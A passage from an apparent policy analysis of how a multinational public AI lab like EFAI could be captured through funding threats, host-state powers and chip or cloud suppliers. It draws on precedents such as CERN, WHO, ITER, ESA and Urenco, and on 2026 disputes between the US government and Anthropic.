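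A large reserve would protect the lab but would be expensive. To survive two years without the 40% funder, the lab would need €2.4 billion, or 80% of a year's budget, and finance ministries tend to see idle money as a reason to pay less. The lab could also cut its spending. If it cut a fifth on the day payments stopped, the original €600 million would last a year instead of six months, though long-term computing contracts may prevent it from cutting that quickly.

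### CERN's dues and the end of cooperation with Russia

CERN relies on assessed contributions, which its convention bases on each state's average net national income over three years. The convention also lets the Council cap any member's share of a programme's cost. For 2026, CERN is asking its 25 members for 1,232 million Swiss francs. Germany owes 20.4% of this, and if it left, the others would have to pay about 26% more to raise the same total.

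The convention makes it difficult for a state to leave suddenly. No state could leave during the first seven years. Since then, a withdrawal has taken effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice, 12 to 24 months later. A member that doesn't pay loses its vote only when its arrears exceed two years' contributions, and the lab in the example above would run out of money long before then.

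CERN has little other money to draw on if its member states withhold their contributions. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), these contributions made up CHF 1,227.5 million of its CHF 1,438.3 million revenue, and donations only about 1%. It also had a cumulative budget deficit of CHF 220.4 million. CERN's protection is that its members usually pay and that they share small losses. When the Council waived Ukraine's contribution of about CHF 1 million for 2025, the member states covered it in proportion to their own payments.

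Russia's departure was a somewhat larger test. Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and took part under a five-year agreement. The Council suspended the country's observer status in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and decided in December 2023 to let the agreement expire. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported that cooperation ended on 30 November 2024.

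Mnich (2023), in *CERN Status and News*, listed what CERN would have to replace without Russia. The lab had set aside CHF 40 million for parts that Russia had promised for an upgrade of its main accelerator. Other funding agencies would cover Russia's CHF 2.3 million a year towards running the experiments, 4.4% of that budget. The remaining partners would share a further CHF 19.8 million shortfall for detector upgrades. Staff were harder to replace. Mnich estimated that the experiments could lose the equivalent of 80 essential full-time staff, although this included people from an institute near Moscow that CERN kept working with. Dawn (2024) reported a CERN spokesperson as saying that the split would not delay the accelerator upgrade.

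CERN coped well with ending its cooperation with Russia, but the sums were small for an organisation with an annual budget of more than CHF 1.4 billion. CERN also chose the date, more than two and a half years after Russia invaded Ukraine. Losing Germany on a date Germany chose would be much worse.

Large members have influenced CERN without leaving. In 1985 a review led by the biologist John Kendrew recommended that Britain stay but cut its contribution by a quarter. The Council then commissioned an outside review of CERN's management and costs, and Britain stayed. More recently, Sperlich reported in *CERN* that an official from Germany's research ministry had said Germany could not provide the planned funding for CERN's next collider. Estimates of the collider's cost range from €10 billion to more than €20 billion. Germany could exert influence by declining to pay more, without having missed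 a payment or threatened to leave.

Assessed contributions protect the budget members have already agreed to, but the largest funder can still refuse the next increase. A frontier AI lab would face this problem every year, whereas CERN faces it only when it plans a new collider, every few decades.

### Earmarked money at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, gives each member state one vote but gets most of its money from voluntary contributions. These made up $2.6 billion of its $3.1 billion revenue in 2025, according to Think Global Health, an online magazine. Of the $2.5 billion that went to WHO's programme budget, only 8% was fully flexible or reserved for broad themes. Donors had earmarked the rest, about $2.3 billion, or nearly three-quarters of WHO's total revenue. Leclerc (2026), in *World Health Organization at a crossroads*,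 a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that more than 85% of voluntary funds are tightly earmarked.

Members vote on WHO's programme, but donors decide which parts of it to fund. Leclerc describes the result as a mismatch, in which WHO follows donors' priorities, such as health security, at the expense of other needs. Every member could vote for more work on heart disease, and it still might not happen if no donor wanted to pay for it. Similarly, a state might give an AI lab €500 million for coding models and nothing for safety testing, without ever having to vote against safety testing.

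The United States supplied 16–18% of WHO's funding. On 20 January 2025 President Trump began the country's withdrawal, giving the year's notice that American law requires, and the exit took effect on 22 January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* reported that by then the country owed about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. WHO pointed to a congressional resolution that lets the country leave only after meeting its financial obligations for the current year, but the United States left anyway. This case matches the row in the table above where notice adds nothing.

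Leclerc puts the sudden shortfall at $1.3 billion, or 18% of the previous budget. WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and its headquarters departments from 67 to 36. Leclerc also reports staff cuts of 25%. Think Global Health reports a fall of nearly 10% during 2025, and the two figures may differ because many people left later. Support for WHO's emergency fund fell by more than 30%. In May 2026 WHO declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in central Africa, and Britain warned WHO's executive board that the emergencies programme did not have enough money.

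A state that carries out its threat to leave also gives up its influence. The United States gained more from the United Nations by withholding money while remaining a member. In 1999 Congress made payment of most American arrears conditional on lower dues, and the following year the other members agreed to cut the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. A large funder may therefore be able to bargain over the formula that sets members' dues.

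WHO's members decided in 2022 to raise assessed contributions to 50% of the core budget by 2030–31, from 16% in 2020–21. WHO's *Assessed contributions* explains that these contributions are predictable and reduce dependence on a few donors. Leclerc says they now cover around 40% of the budget, which looks high. The American assessment for 2025 was about $135 million, or 22% of the total, so all members owed roughly $610 million a year. Over two years, that is 29% of the reduced $4.2 billion budget. This estimate includes the American share but not the latest increase in dues. The same dues would have been 23% of the original $5.3 billion budget, so the cuts bring WHO closer to its target without raising any money.

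Raising dues would only partly solve the problem, because members can pay late. In addition to the United States, 46 states failed to pay their 2025 dues within the year. But dues do weaken the link between a state's wealth and its influence over the WHO's programme. China now pays the most in dues, though its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). China therefore cannot decide alone how the large sum it pays in dues is spent.

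### ITER's contributions in kind

A state can also contribute work instead of money. ITER, the fusion project in southern France, receives about 90% of its members' construction contributions in kind. Each of the seven members has a domestic agency that orders components from that member's industry and delivers them to the site. The member receives a fixed credit for each component, however much it costs to make.

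ITER sometimes divides a single job between several members so that each can develop its own fusion industry. Europe and Japan made the large D-shaped magnets that surround the reactor, and Europe and South Korea split the nine sectors of its steel vacuum vessel. Each member uses its own factories and contractors, but the parts must fit together to within millimetres.

The arrangement gives members leverage over the director-general, who is responsible for finishing the machine but does not control the contracts. If a magnet is late, the director-general cannot dismiss the supplier or order the magnet elsewhere. A domestic agency also has reason to resist a design change that would make its component more expensive, because it would receive no extra credit for the added expense. In 2013, a management assessment led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the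 United States, criticised this division of authority and urged the members to replace the director-general quickly. Bernard Bigot, who took over as director-general in 2015, obtained a joint board with the heads of the domestic agencies and a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

When ITER's members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to switch the reactor on in 2016. By 2024 the estimate had passed €20 billion, and the project's leaders expected research to start in 2034. In-kind contributions explain only part of the delay and added cost. ITER is the first machine of its kind, the pandemic closed factories, and engineers found defects in vessel sectors and cooling pipes that needed long repairs. The true cost is also hard to know, because each member pays for its components in its own currency and does not have to publish the price.

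Russia's role in ITER shows how hard it is to replace a member that supplies specialised parts. In November 2022, while CERN was preparing to end its cooperation with Russia, Russia shipped a ring magnet nine metres across to ITER. The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and no other country had a spare magnet of that kind.

EFAI's member states will also contribute in kind, since the Élysée describes public computing capacity as their part of the agreement. Computing time is easier to replace than a magnet, but a late allocation could still delay a training run. The lab could value each contribution in advance and require a state that delivers more than 30 days late to pay the market price in cash. The director could then rent computers elsewhere, if any were available.

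### Geographic return at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) tries to spend its members' cash contributions in the countries that provided them, a rule called geographic return. It calculates each country's return coefficient by dividing the country's share of the value of contracts by its share of contributions. A country that pays 10% of contributions and whose companies receive 8% of the work has a coefficient of 0.8, and ESA then looks for ways to give that country's companies more work. Members can also choose how much to pay for most of ESA's programmes, so a government that wants its companies to build part of a rocket can get them a role by paying into that programme.

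Critics say ESA's geographic return rule makes its projects more expensive. The Ariane 6 rocket has suppliers in 13 countries. It first flew in 2024, about four years late, and the members had already agreed to subsidise it by up to €340 million a year. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed geographic return for splitting the industry into too many small suppliers and recommended phasing it out. However, Ariane 6 may also cost more because it flies much less often than its American rival, Falcon 9, and cannot reuse its boosters. Without a similar rocket built under open competition, nobody can say how much of the extra cost comes from the rule.

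The defence is that governments pay more when they know the money will come back to their own companies. In November 2025 ESA's members pledged a record €22.1 billion for three years, compared with €16.9 billion in 2022. Worries about Russia and relying on the United States must account for some of the increase, but it still contrasts sharply with the funding of WHO, whose members get few contracts in return for their dues.

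Milder versions exist. CERN also calculates a return coefficient, and its *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes a member as "poorly balanced" if its coefficient for supply contracts is below 1. Companies from such countries can sometimes win a contract by matching a lower bid from elsewhere, so CERN does not pay extra. ESA has begun to try "fair contribution", which reverses its usual rule by holding the competition first and then adjusting what each country pays to match the contracts its companies won.

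An AI lab's members would gain less from geographic return. If the lab spent 60% of its €3 billion budget on American chips and other goods from outside the membership, only €1.2 billion would remain to divide among members. The state that contributes 40% of the budget, also €1.2 billion, would get €480 million of work. To return more, the lab would have to spread its researchers across many countries, but the Oxford memo recommends concentrating them in a few places.

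### Ways to weaken the threat

The simplest remedy is to make members commit for several years at once. Under a five-year treaty budget, a large funder could bargain only once every five years instead of every year. But legislatures would still have to release the money. In December 2007, about a year after the United States signed the ITER agreement, Congress gave the project less than $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested.

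Vaccine funding offers a stronger version, in which governments make legally binding pledges to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, some lasting about 20 years. The facility sells bonds against these pledges so that it can spend the money early. A government that stopped paying would damage its own reputation as a borrower. If a lab's members pledged €1 billion a year for ten years, the lab could raise about €8 billion immediately at 4% interest. But it would then have used up ten years of pledges, and would have to ask the same governments for new ones if costs rose.

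EFAI's private backers may provide up to four-fifths of its initial funding, if their €800 million is part of the total that Telecompaper reports. Whether they could use their yearly payments as leverage depends on whether the commitments are legally binding, which is not yet public.

An endowment removes the threat to stop paying, because the lab already has the money. But a fund that pays out 4% a year would need €75 billion to support a €3 billion budget. At that rate, the €800 million promised to EFAI would yield €32 million a year, which could pay for a safety team that no funder could close, but not for training large models.

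A pooled fund mixes all contributions and lets the lab's board decide how to spend them. This prevents earmarking, though some donors would give less if they could not choose the purpose. As a compromise, the lab could accept earmarked money but put a fixed share of it into the common budget. With a 25% levy, €125 million of the €500 million that the state gave for coding models would go to work it had not chosen. The levy would have to apply to computing time as well, or donors would give that instead of money.

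Exit charges make leaving more expensive. Under the ITER agreement, a member that withdraws still owes its full contribution to construction. Britain agreed to pay about £30 billion towards commitments it had made as an EU member, but it also wanted an orderly departure and a trade agreement. WHO had nothing comparable to withhold from the United States. An AI lab could withhold model access and computing time, which might work well against a state that depended on them.

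A deposit would be more reliable than a charge. If the 40% funder had to deposit one year's contribution (€1.2 billion) when it joined, and forfeited it by leaving early, the lab could cover the missing contributions for an extra 12 months. A larger reserve would give the same protection, but with a deposit the member who creates the risk pays for it. The charge should not be so high that nobody can leave, because leaving may be the only protection a small, regularly outvoted state has against a lab that someone else has captured.

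The lab could also earn its own money by selling access to its models. Thousands of small customers could not easily coordinate a threat to leave. But a single ministry or company that provided 40% of its revenue would have the same power as the 40% funder, and could probably cancel with much less than a year's notice. Customers also want new models quickly, which would bring back some of the commercial pressure that a public lab is supposed to avoid. The lab could limit any buyer to, say, 10% of sales if it had enough buyers to refuse larger orders.

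### Whether the remedies can keep up with AI costs

AI projects already involve large sums for this kind of funding. The European Commission hopes private investors will pay two-thirds of the cost of its seven AI gigafactories (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The total of €30 billion is about €4.3 billion per gigafactory, more than CERN's members pay in three years. Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 raised more than four times what ESA's members had pledged for three years.

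The growth of a frontier lab's costs is a harder problem than their size. Suppose a treaty gives a lab €15 billion for five years, and its costs start at €3 billion a year and grow 2.4-fold annually, the rate the Oxford memo gives for training runs. The lab would spend €3 billion in the first year and €7.2 billion in the second, then use up the remaining €4.8 billion about three months into the third. If costs only doubled each year, the money would last two and a half years. Staff and building costs do not rise this fast, so the whole budget would probably grow more slowly, but a five-year treaty is still unlikely to fund five years at the frontier.

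The members could let contributions rise automatically with costs, but at the same rate of growth, a state that paid €300 million in the first year would owe about €1.7 billion in the third. Few finance ministries would agree to that in advance. Reserves would also run out faster as costs grew. The €600 million that would last six months after the 40% funder left would last only two and a half months if the funder left a year later. Sales revenue is the only remedy that could plausibly grow as fast as costs, and that would require people to prefer the lab's models to those of its much richer competitors.

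A lab that studies new architectures on a steady budget avoids most of this difficulty. One that also wants to train large models could divide its funding along the lines of CERN's convention. Members of CERN choose which programmes to join, and the Council can set a minimum period of participation and a spending limit for each. An AI lab could pay for its staff, security and safety testing from assessed contributions, with a low cap on any one state's share. It could treat each large training run as a separate programme and start only after the participating states had paid the full cost. A state that provided 40% of the money for a run could still prevent the next one by refusing to join, but it could not stop safety tests on a model the lab had already trained.

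## Host states and suppliers: control without a vote

The host state can stop the lab's work even if it pays only 2% of the budget and has one vote in 20, because its police can enter the data centre and switch off the computers. That would halt even safety tests on a model the lab has already trained, which another state cannot do by staying out of the next training run. A company that supplies the lab with chips or cloud services can also stop the lab's work.

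### What a host government can do

A host government that wanted something from the lab would probably start by delaying permits, which would attract less attention than sending in police. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips uses roughly 150–200 megawatts, about as much as 400,000 European homes, and it needs more each time it grows. In 2022 Ireland's grid operator began turning away most new data centres around Dublin because the network there was short of capacity. A host could give the same reason for delaying the lab's expansion, and the other members would struggle to prove that the shortage was an excuse.

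The host also influences who works at the lab. If EFAI's main site were in France, EU law would make it hard for France to keep out a Finnish researcher, but it could refuse a visa to an Indian or American one. Security clearances give the host more control, because its security service can reject a candidate without explaining why. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield notes that AI companies may need help from their own state's intelligence agencies to protect model weights against other states. An agency that helps learns where the weights are and who has access to them.

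In an emergency, a government can take over a company's decisions without buying shares. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on scarce goods to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production to China. The Netherlands is one of EFAI's seven members, and it could use the same law against a lab on its territory unless a treaty ruled that out.

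Copying the weights would be harder to detect than any of this, because the original would stay in place and the lab might never find out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive.

### What headquarters agreements promise

International organisations protect themselves with a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the host state. The host usually promises not to enter the premises or search the archives without permission, to exempt the organisation from lawsuits and taxes, and to admit its staff. CERN has had such an agreement with Switzerland since 1955. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, CERN's founders chose Switzerland for its neutrality. The site later expanded into France, so CERN now has two host states.

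These immunities have limits. ITER must obey French nuclear safety law, and in January 2022 the French regulator refused to let it start welding its reactor vessel until it answered safety questions. That was legitimate control, but a host with similar power over AI safety could delay any model it disliked. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that international organisations generally have no more immunity than foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. Selling access to a lab's models would be a commercial activity. Immunity also protects only the lab, so the host can still give orders to its electricity company and cloud provider.

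Enforcement against the host is slow at best. Many agreements send disputes to an arbitration panel, which cannot enforce its rulings. The United States promised in 1947 to let people invited by the United Nations reach the UN headquarters in New York. In 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video.

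A lab under EU law would be protected by a stronger court, because the EU's Court of Justice can fine member states that ignore its judgments. In July 2016 Slovenian police searched their country's central bank and seized documents and computers containing European Central Bank files that EU law protects. The court did not rule against Slovenia until December 2020, almost four and a half years later. After such a ruling, a state that had seized a lab's computers could return them but keep a copy of the model's weights, and the model would be obsolete by then.

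The other members can act faster by withholding money or moving the lab. The threat to move is credible only if another site already has enough electricity and computers.

### Eurodif: a stake in a plant on someone else's territory

In 1973 France and four other European countries founded Eurodif to build a plant at Tricastin, in southern France, that would enrich uranium for reactor fuel. Sweden soon left, and in 1975 Iran took over Sweden's 10% stake. Iran held it indirectly, by owning 40% of a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. The Shah's government also lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion for construction. In return, Iran could buy a tenth of the plant's output, which at full capacity would fuel about nine large reactors.

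The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran's new government cancelled its enrichment contracts and stopped paying. Eurodif, which was French-controlled, demanded damages from its Iranian partner, and a Paris court let it freeze the money that France owed Iran on the loan. Iran argued that the assets of a foreign state were immune, but in 1984 France's highest civil court ruled that this immunity did not cover money tied to the same commercial venture as the claim.

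Iran later wanted the uranium after all, but France refused to deliver it. The two governments settled in stages between 1986 and 1991, partly while pro-Iranian groups held French hostages in Lebanon. France repaid about $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

Iran broke the Eurodif contract first, which weakens the case as an example of betrayal by a host. Belgium, Italy and Spain also owned shares in the plant and received uranium, but they stayed on good terms with France, so their shares never had to protect them from the host. When Iran's relations with France broke down, its shares gave it a claim to money, which took more than a decade to settle, but no way to get the uranium out of France.

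An AI lab's members would be more exposed to a cutoff than countries that receive reactor fuel, which can store enough for several years. If a member uses a model over the internet, the host can cut off access in minutes, and the member has no stored supply to fall back on.

### Urenco: three hosts and one committee

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany chose a different arrangement for their enrichment company, Urenco. Under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970, a joint committee with one representative from each government oversees security, safeguards against weapons use, and exports of technology and uranium. Each government has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. Managers run the commercial business. The British and Dutch governments now own a third each, and two German energy companies share the rest.

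The location of the plants matters as much as the committee. Urenco enriches uranium at Almelo in the Netherlands, at Capenhurst in England and, since 1985, at Gronau in Germany. If Britain seized Capenhurst, its partners would still have two plants and people who knew how to run them. Britain would gain little it did not already have, and could lose its part in the shared business. None of the three countries has seized a plant in more than 50 years, although they are close allies and have had little reason to try.

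The unanimity rule lets each partner restrain the others. In the late 1970s the Netherlands delayed Urenco's planned sales to Brazil because it wanted stricter controls on the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce. Germany had a large reactor contract with Brazil and disliked the delay. The dispute strengthened the case for a plant on German soil, because a state that can build its own plant has less reason to fear a partner's veto.

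This arrangement exposed Urenco's centrifuge designs to theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch subcontractor from 1972 to 1975. He visited the Almelo plant and translated German centrifuge designs, which he then took to Pakistan for its nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran, which had received no uranium from Eurodif, built its own enrichment plant with centrifuges based on Urenco's designs.

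Because all three Urenco partners possessed the technology, no single host could lock the others out, but there were also more places to steal it from. Each extra partner brought its own subcontractors and its own standards for vetting staff. Sharing the technology contributed to Khan's theft, but a careless national programme could also have hired him.

### Chips, updates and cloud services

An AI lab could copy Urenco's three sites and still depend on one foreign supplier. Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the goods that nuclear exporters control. Each of those goods has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading processors, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Because the chips contain American technology, US export rules can apply even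 when a shipment never passes through the United States.

Export licences can also divide a lab's members. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that exempted 18 close partners from limits on advanced chips. The list included five of EFAI's seven members (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) but not Luxembourg or Poland. For most countries off the list, the ordinary limit was about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, half of what one European gigafactory is supposed to contain. The rule in effect made the five exempt countries better sites for a lab than the other two, until the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before most of it came into force.

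The EU's gigafactory programme, which relies on American chips, is the clearest current case of this dependence. Stan reports that each centre would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre in the EU today. According to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026), the European Commission wants this "sovereign" infrastructure to be running by mid-2028. All seven centres would need at least 700,000 chips in total. Europe would own the buildings and, with private investors, the machines, but it would still need American permission to buy the chips and to replace them a few years later.

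Chips that have already arrived are harder to take away. They keep working if the supplier stops sending software updates, but the lab would be left with known security flaws and may be unable to run newer programs efficiently. Accepting updates also carries a risk, because whoever signs them could add a restriction or a weakness. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. Members of the US Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, which would help catch smugglers but would also build a foreign government's requirement into the lab's machines.

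A cloud provider can act much faster. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, then prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. The court's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands offered no protection against a supplier that had to obey American law.

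A lab that rents its computers from an American cloud company would face this risk on top of any contract rights the company held as an investor. American law can also require the company to hand over data it stores abroad.

### How Washington used its position in 2026

The US government appoints none of Anthropic's directors, but in 2026 it interrupted the company's business twice.

The first dispute was over how the government could use Anthropic's models. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that Anthropic had refused to back down over the possible use of its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The designation let the Pentagon remove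 Anthropic's Claude models from its systems and bar them from defence work.

American courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani). Seven months after the dispute began, Anthropic was still shut out of defence work.

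The June order was broader and took effect within hours. On the afternoon of 12 June, days after Anthropic widely released its Fable 5 model, the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

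The two sides explained the order differently. Anthropic said the letter did not specify the security concern. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's handling of vulnerabilities. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls after a review. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) gives the date as 30 June and reports that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

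Ten days before the June order, Trump had set up a voluntary scheme that let the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one source, that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. A voluntary request like this carries more weight when a competitor has just lost its two best models for refusing, or failing, to satisfy the same government.

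The December case is less certain because it is disputed whether anyone asked for a pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, but that it was unclear whether all had agreed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government systems, then pushed back on reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

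In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported these to the US government, consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the White House promoted the statement alongside one from the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who called cooperation with the companies essential to national security.

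None of this is capture as defined for a public lab. A government may have good reasons to restrict a dangerous model, and many people would want it to keep a flaw in internet security quiet until banks had fixed their systems. But the same powers would work against a lab owned by several states. If such a lab in California had received the June order, its British and Japanese staff could have lost access to a model their own governments had paid for. If a lab in France found a weakness in encryption, French intelligence might hear of it weeks before the Polish government.

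A charter could require the lab to give every member any security finding that it gives the host. Seven governments would then know about an unrepaired flaw, and each could be tempted to exploit it.

### Several sites

Putting computers in several countries limits what any one host can seize. Swissinfo describes the EU's early plans for a "CERN for AI" as a network of hubs with no single headquarters. But if every site holds a full copy of the weights, a thief needs to succeed at only one. If the chance of theft were 2% a year at each site, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 4% with two sites and 10% with five.

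| Number of sites | Share of computers one host can seize | Chance of at least one theft in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 20% | 64% |

The 2% is only an illustration, but the risk rises with every site unless the lab spends more on guarding each one. Each added site also gives less extra protection from a host. A second site cuts the share that one host can seize by 50 percentage points, while going from three sites to five cuts it by only 13. Two or three sites therefore seem better than one in every member state. Each needs to be large enough to run the lab's main models alone, since a small backup office would be useless after a seizure. Members also have to check export rules before moving chips between sites, because a transfer to another country may need a new American licence.

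### Copies of the weights under joint custody

If a lab's weights stay encrypted until enough members agree to unlock them, as in MacAskill's design, the lab can keep copies in several countries. A stolen copy would be unreadable, and members could still recover the model if the host shut the main site. Iran had no comparable way to recover its share of Eurodif's output.

Encryption protects stored weights much better than weights in use. A computer has to decrypt the model to run it, and a host with physical access to the machine can try to read it then. Some processors keep data encrypted in memory to prevent this, but in October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from servers with this protection, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the hardware, which outsiders rarely have but a host's police could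 get.

Joint custody can also slow the response to an emergency. If five of seven governments must supply keys before engineers can restore a model, an attacker could keep it offline by disabling three governments' key systems. Requiring fewer keys makes recovery easier, but also makes it easier for a few members to open the weights without the others knowing.

### Stockpiled chips

A stock of spare chips gives the lab time if a supplier stops deliveries. If 5% of its chips fail each year, a lab with 100,000 needs 15,000 spares to last three years. At €35,000 each, they would cost €525 million. Le Fil IA reports about 11,400 processors for EFAI. A lab of that size would need roughly 1,700 spares, which would cost about €60 million.

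The spares would keep the lab working, but not at the frontier. If the cost of leading training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, as the Oxford memo projects, competitors will spend almost 14 times as much per run after three years.

Stockpiling spare chips creates security risks because the chips age and have to be stored. A supplier that has cut the lab off will probably not fix flaws in its chips either, so the lab would be running machines with weaknesses that attackers can read about. Thousands of unused chips are also attractive to smugglers, and a host state can seize a warehouse as easily as a data centre. If the lab bought all its spares in one batch, someone who tampered with that batch could compromise every replacement.

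### Members that supply key equipment

Mutual dependence gives the lab's members something to withhold in return. EFAI already has a strong candidate for this leverage in the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. German companies supply the mirrors and lasers for those machines. If Washington refused chip licences to the lab, the two countries could threaten to halt servicing of ASML's machines in American factories.

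The Nexperia dispute suggests that such threats can work. After the Dutch government intervened, China stopped exports of the chips Nexperia packages there, which are most of its output. European carmakers began to run short within weeks, and on 19 November 2025 the Dutch government suspended its order. Dependence on a supplier also complicated Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the White House chief of staff let Anthropic keep supplying the agency despite the designation. Intelligence agencies were short of Nvidia's newest chips, and Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones.

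A Dutch threat would be harder to carry out than the Chinese one. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by blocking their export. ASML would lose some of its largest customers, and TSMC would have reason to fear being next. A long dispute would also reduce the supply of chips the lab itself needed. The threat is more useful for discouraging a complete cut-off than for winning an argument over one delayed licence.

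Relying on equipment suppliers also creates security risks. A state that protects the lab in this way can ask for access to the lab's models and places for its own engineers, and each new group of insiders could be the source of a leak like Khan's. The equipment also becomes a target, because a rival that can copy it no longer has to fear the threat. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine with help from the company's former engineers.

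## Dividing decisions among separate bodies

A state that supplies key equipment or pays a large part of the budget will probably want some say in what the lab does. If a single board makes every important decision, the state only has to influence that board. A lab can make capture harder by dividing the decisions among several bodies with different members.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines a similar choice for international AI rules. A central institution can be cheaper to lobby because it provides "a single locus of influence". But powerful parties also have an advantage when there are many institutions, because they can afford to send people to every meeting. The same applies inside a lab, where Luxembourg can send one capable delegate to a council of states but would struggle to follow five specialist committees as closely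 as Germany could.

### Ways to divide decisions

Giving different decisions to different bodies limits the damage from capture more than it prevents capture. A finance committee might set the lab's budget, a scientific board choose the research programmes, and a safety board decide which models to release. A state that controlled the finance committee would then have no vote on releases. But the division would not make the budget any harder to control, and the state could use that control to leave the safety board without money for testing.

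A lab can also require several bodies to approve the same decision. Suppose a party has an independent 20% chance of gaining control of each body.

| Bodies that must all agree | Chance of controlling all of them | Chance of controlling at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

A party must control all three bodies to push a decision through, but only one to block it. Requiring all three to approve a decision therefore protects a lab well against a funder that wants a premature release, but poorly against a state that wants to stop the lab from competing with that state's companies. The 0.8% chance of controlling all three is also optimistic because it assumes the bodies are independent. If the same few governments choose the members of all three, the chance could be much closer to 20%, the chance of controlling a single body.

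Another option is to let many bodies act independently, so that there is no central decision to capture. The internet works partly like this. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) explains that separate organisations handle the internet's technical standards, regional blocks of addresses and domain names, and none runs the whole network. In September 2026 more than 30 countries called for stronger controls on frontier AI and proposed exploring a new international institution. Komaitis would rather build up national institutes that test AI models and share their methods. His precedent is the spread of computer security teams after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988. He does not want to copy the internet's organisations, because a few companies control much of the computing power and expertise in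 AI.

Independent sites are better suited to testing models than to releasing them. If seven national institutes test a model and one state suppresses its institute's findings, the other six can still publish theirs. But if seven sites can each release the weights, the least cautious site decides for everyone. If each site independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 30%.

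### One release and three bodies

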